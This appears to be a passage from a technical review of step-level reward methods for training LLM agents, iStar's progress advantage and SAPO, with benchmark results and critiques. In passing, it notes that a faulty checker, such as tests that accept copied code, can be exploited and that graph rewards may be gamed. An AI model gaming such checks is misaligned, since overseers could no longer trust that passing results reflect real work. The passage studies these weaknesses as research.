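Progress advantage was tested on locating failed steps with a separate benchmark, Who&When, which contains 184 failed attempts by teams of agents and labels the decisive error in each. The predicted error is the step with the lowest progress advantage. For hand-built teams, accuracy was close to that of AgenTracer, a model trained specifically for this task. The evidence from τ²-Bench and the other three benchmarks covers only whole attempts, because step scores were not tested there.

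### The wrong reference, and bad luck

The proof requires the reference policy used in the reinforcement learning, but developers seldom release it. Qwen3.5-9B-Base, for instance, is the model before any post-training. Using it as the reference means the ratio also reflects everything the model learned in post-training before the reinforcement learning, such as how to format a tool call or address a user. Among the main models, only Olmo3 came with a checkpoint from a late stage of post-training.

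Oh and colleagues measured how much this mismatch hurts performance by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on two puzzle games, then choosing among 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. In Sokoban, where moves have predictable effects, choosing with the true reference picked a successful attempt every time. Using the public base model as the reference improved on random choice by only 4.1 points. Using an average of the base and final models' weights closed about 60% of the gap.

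In the other game, FrozenLake, a move goes as intended only 80% of the time. All three references gave similar gains there, and all fell far short of a perfect choice, because an advantage measures how good the moves were and not whether the attempt succeeded. An attempt made up of good moves will have high log-ratios even if it fails through bad luck. Ignoring luck is right for crediting steps in training, but it makes it harder to pick the attempt that worked.

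### What training favoured

A log-ratio is high for any action that training made more probable, whether or not the action was right. Suppose training raised a wrong refund procedure from 10% to 60% and lowered the correct one from 30% to 20%. Without the factor β, the wrong action scores log 6 = 1.79 and the correct one −0.41. So when a policy scores its own attempts, progress advantage is least likely to catch its systematic mistakes. A scorer from another model family may help, but when Gemma4-4B scored the Qwen agents' airline attempts, the AUC was 0.75 and 0.73, about the same as when the agents scored their own.

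iStar has some protection because new results arrive in every round. If a favoured action keeps leading to failure, the second model will learn to mark it down. It has no protection against a faulty checker, such as tests that accept copied code.

In an example from the airline tasks, the agent correctly refuses to cancel a booking. Progress advantage gives positive scores to its tool calls and to most of the words that state the relevant rule, while plain log-probability gives them low scores. Oh and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure identifies what matters for the goal. But post-training teaches models to write tool calls, so a wrong call in the same format might score just as well. Scoring matched pairs of right and wrong calls, like those in FC-RewardBench, would show whether it does. Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumption of near-optimal training is hard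 to test on public models, whose training details are mostly unknown.

### SAPO: distance to a known answer

Another way to avoid step labels is to use the structure of the task. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, a different team from iStar's, do this for agents that answer questions by searching the web. Each training question comes with a graph of the people, places and things involved, linked by facts, and one node is the answer. An item d links away from the answer scores

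c = 2^(−d)

The answer scores 1, an item one link away from it scores 0.5, and so on. A step's reward is the total score of the items that appear in its search results for the first time, plus the total score of items found earlier that the agent uses in its reasoning for the first time.

In the paper's example, the question is where the director of *Inception* was born. The graph links the film to Christopher Nolan and Nolan to London. If the first search finds Nolan, that step earns 0.5. If the agent then mentions Nolan and its next search finds London, the second step earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

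SAPO standardises these rewards within each attempt, limits them to between −1 and 1, and uses them to adjust the outcome credit:

credit for a step = outcome credit + 0.5 × |outcome credit| × step signal

Steps get credit between 0.5 and 1.5 in a successful attempt with an outcome credit of +1, and between −1.5 and −0.5 in a failed attempt with an outcome credit of −1. Unlike iStar, SAPO never rewards a good step in a failed attempt; it only discourages that step less. If every attempt has the same result, the outcome credit is zero and so is the step signal. Tying step credit to the outcome makes the graph reward harder to exploit, but of no use on questions the policy can't yet answer.

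The trained agents answered the following shares of questions correctly on four search benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4o (in per cent):

| Model and training | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | xbench-DS | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 19.7 | 4.3 | 20.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, SAPO | 22.2 | 4.9 | 22.0 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, GRPO | 33.2 | 14.9 | 67.0 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, SAPO | 45.7 | 42.8 | 75.0 | 70.9 |

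The 8-billion-parameter model gained between 0.6 and 2.5 points over outcome-only training, and its gain on GAIA amounts to one question out of 103. The 30-billion-parameter model gained far more, including 27.9 points on BrowseComp, but that figure depends on the context limit. At 64K tokens, the limit used in training, GRPO scored 34.2% and SAPO 37.3%. At 128K, GRPO fell to 14.9%, which accounts for most of SAPO's lead. SAPO may have taught the model to search in a more disciplined way, but every result comes from a single run, so the drop could also be specific to one GRPO model.

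Computing the reward adds only about 1% to the time per training step, not counting building the graphs. The method depends on the quality of the graphs, though. With 10% of the nodes deleted, the smaller model scored 19.4% on BrowseComp-ZH, slightly below GRPO. On xbench-DS, deleting nodes made no difference.

Liu and colleagues support the use of distance by showing that correct attempts get closer to the answer. By the fourth step, correct attempts were 0.5 links away on average, compared with 2.6 for incorrect ones. This is partly true by definition, since an agent that finds the answer has reached distance zero. It would be better to test whether distance predicts success among attempts that haven't yet found the answer.

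Distance also misses some useful work. A search earns no reward for ruling out a plausible wrong candidate that isn't in the graph, or for following a valid route to the answer that the graph leaves out. Like rewards that match a reference answer, SAPO works only for questions with one definite answer, known in advance.
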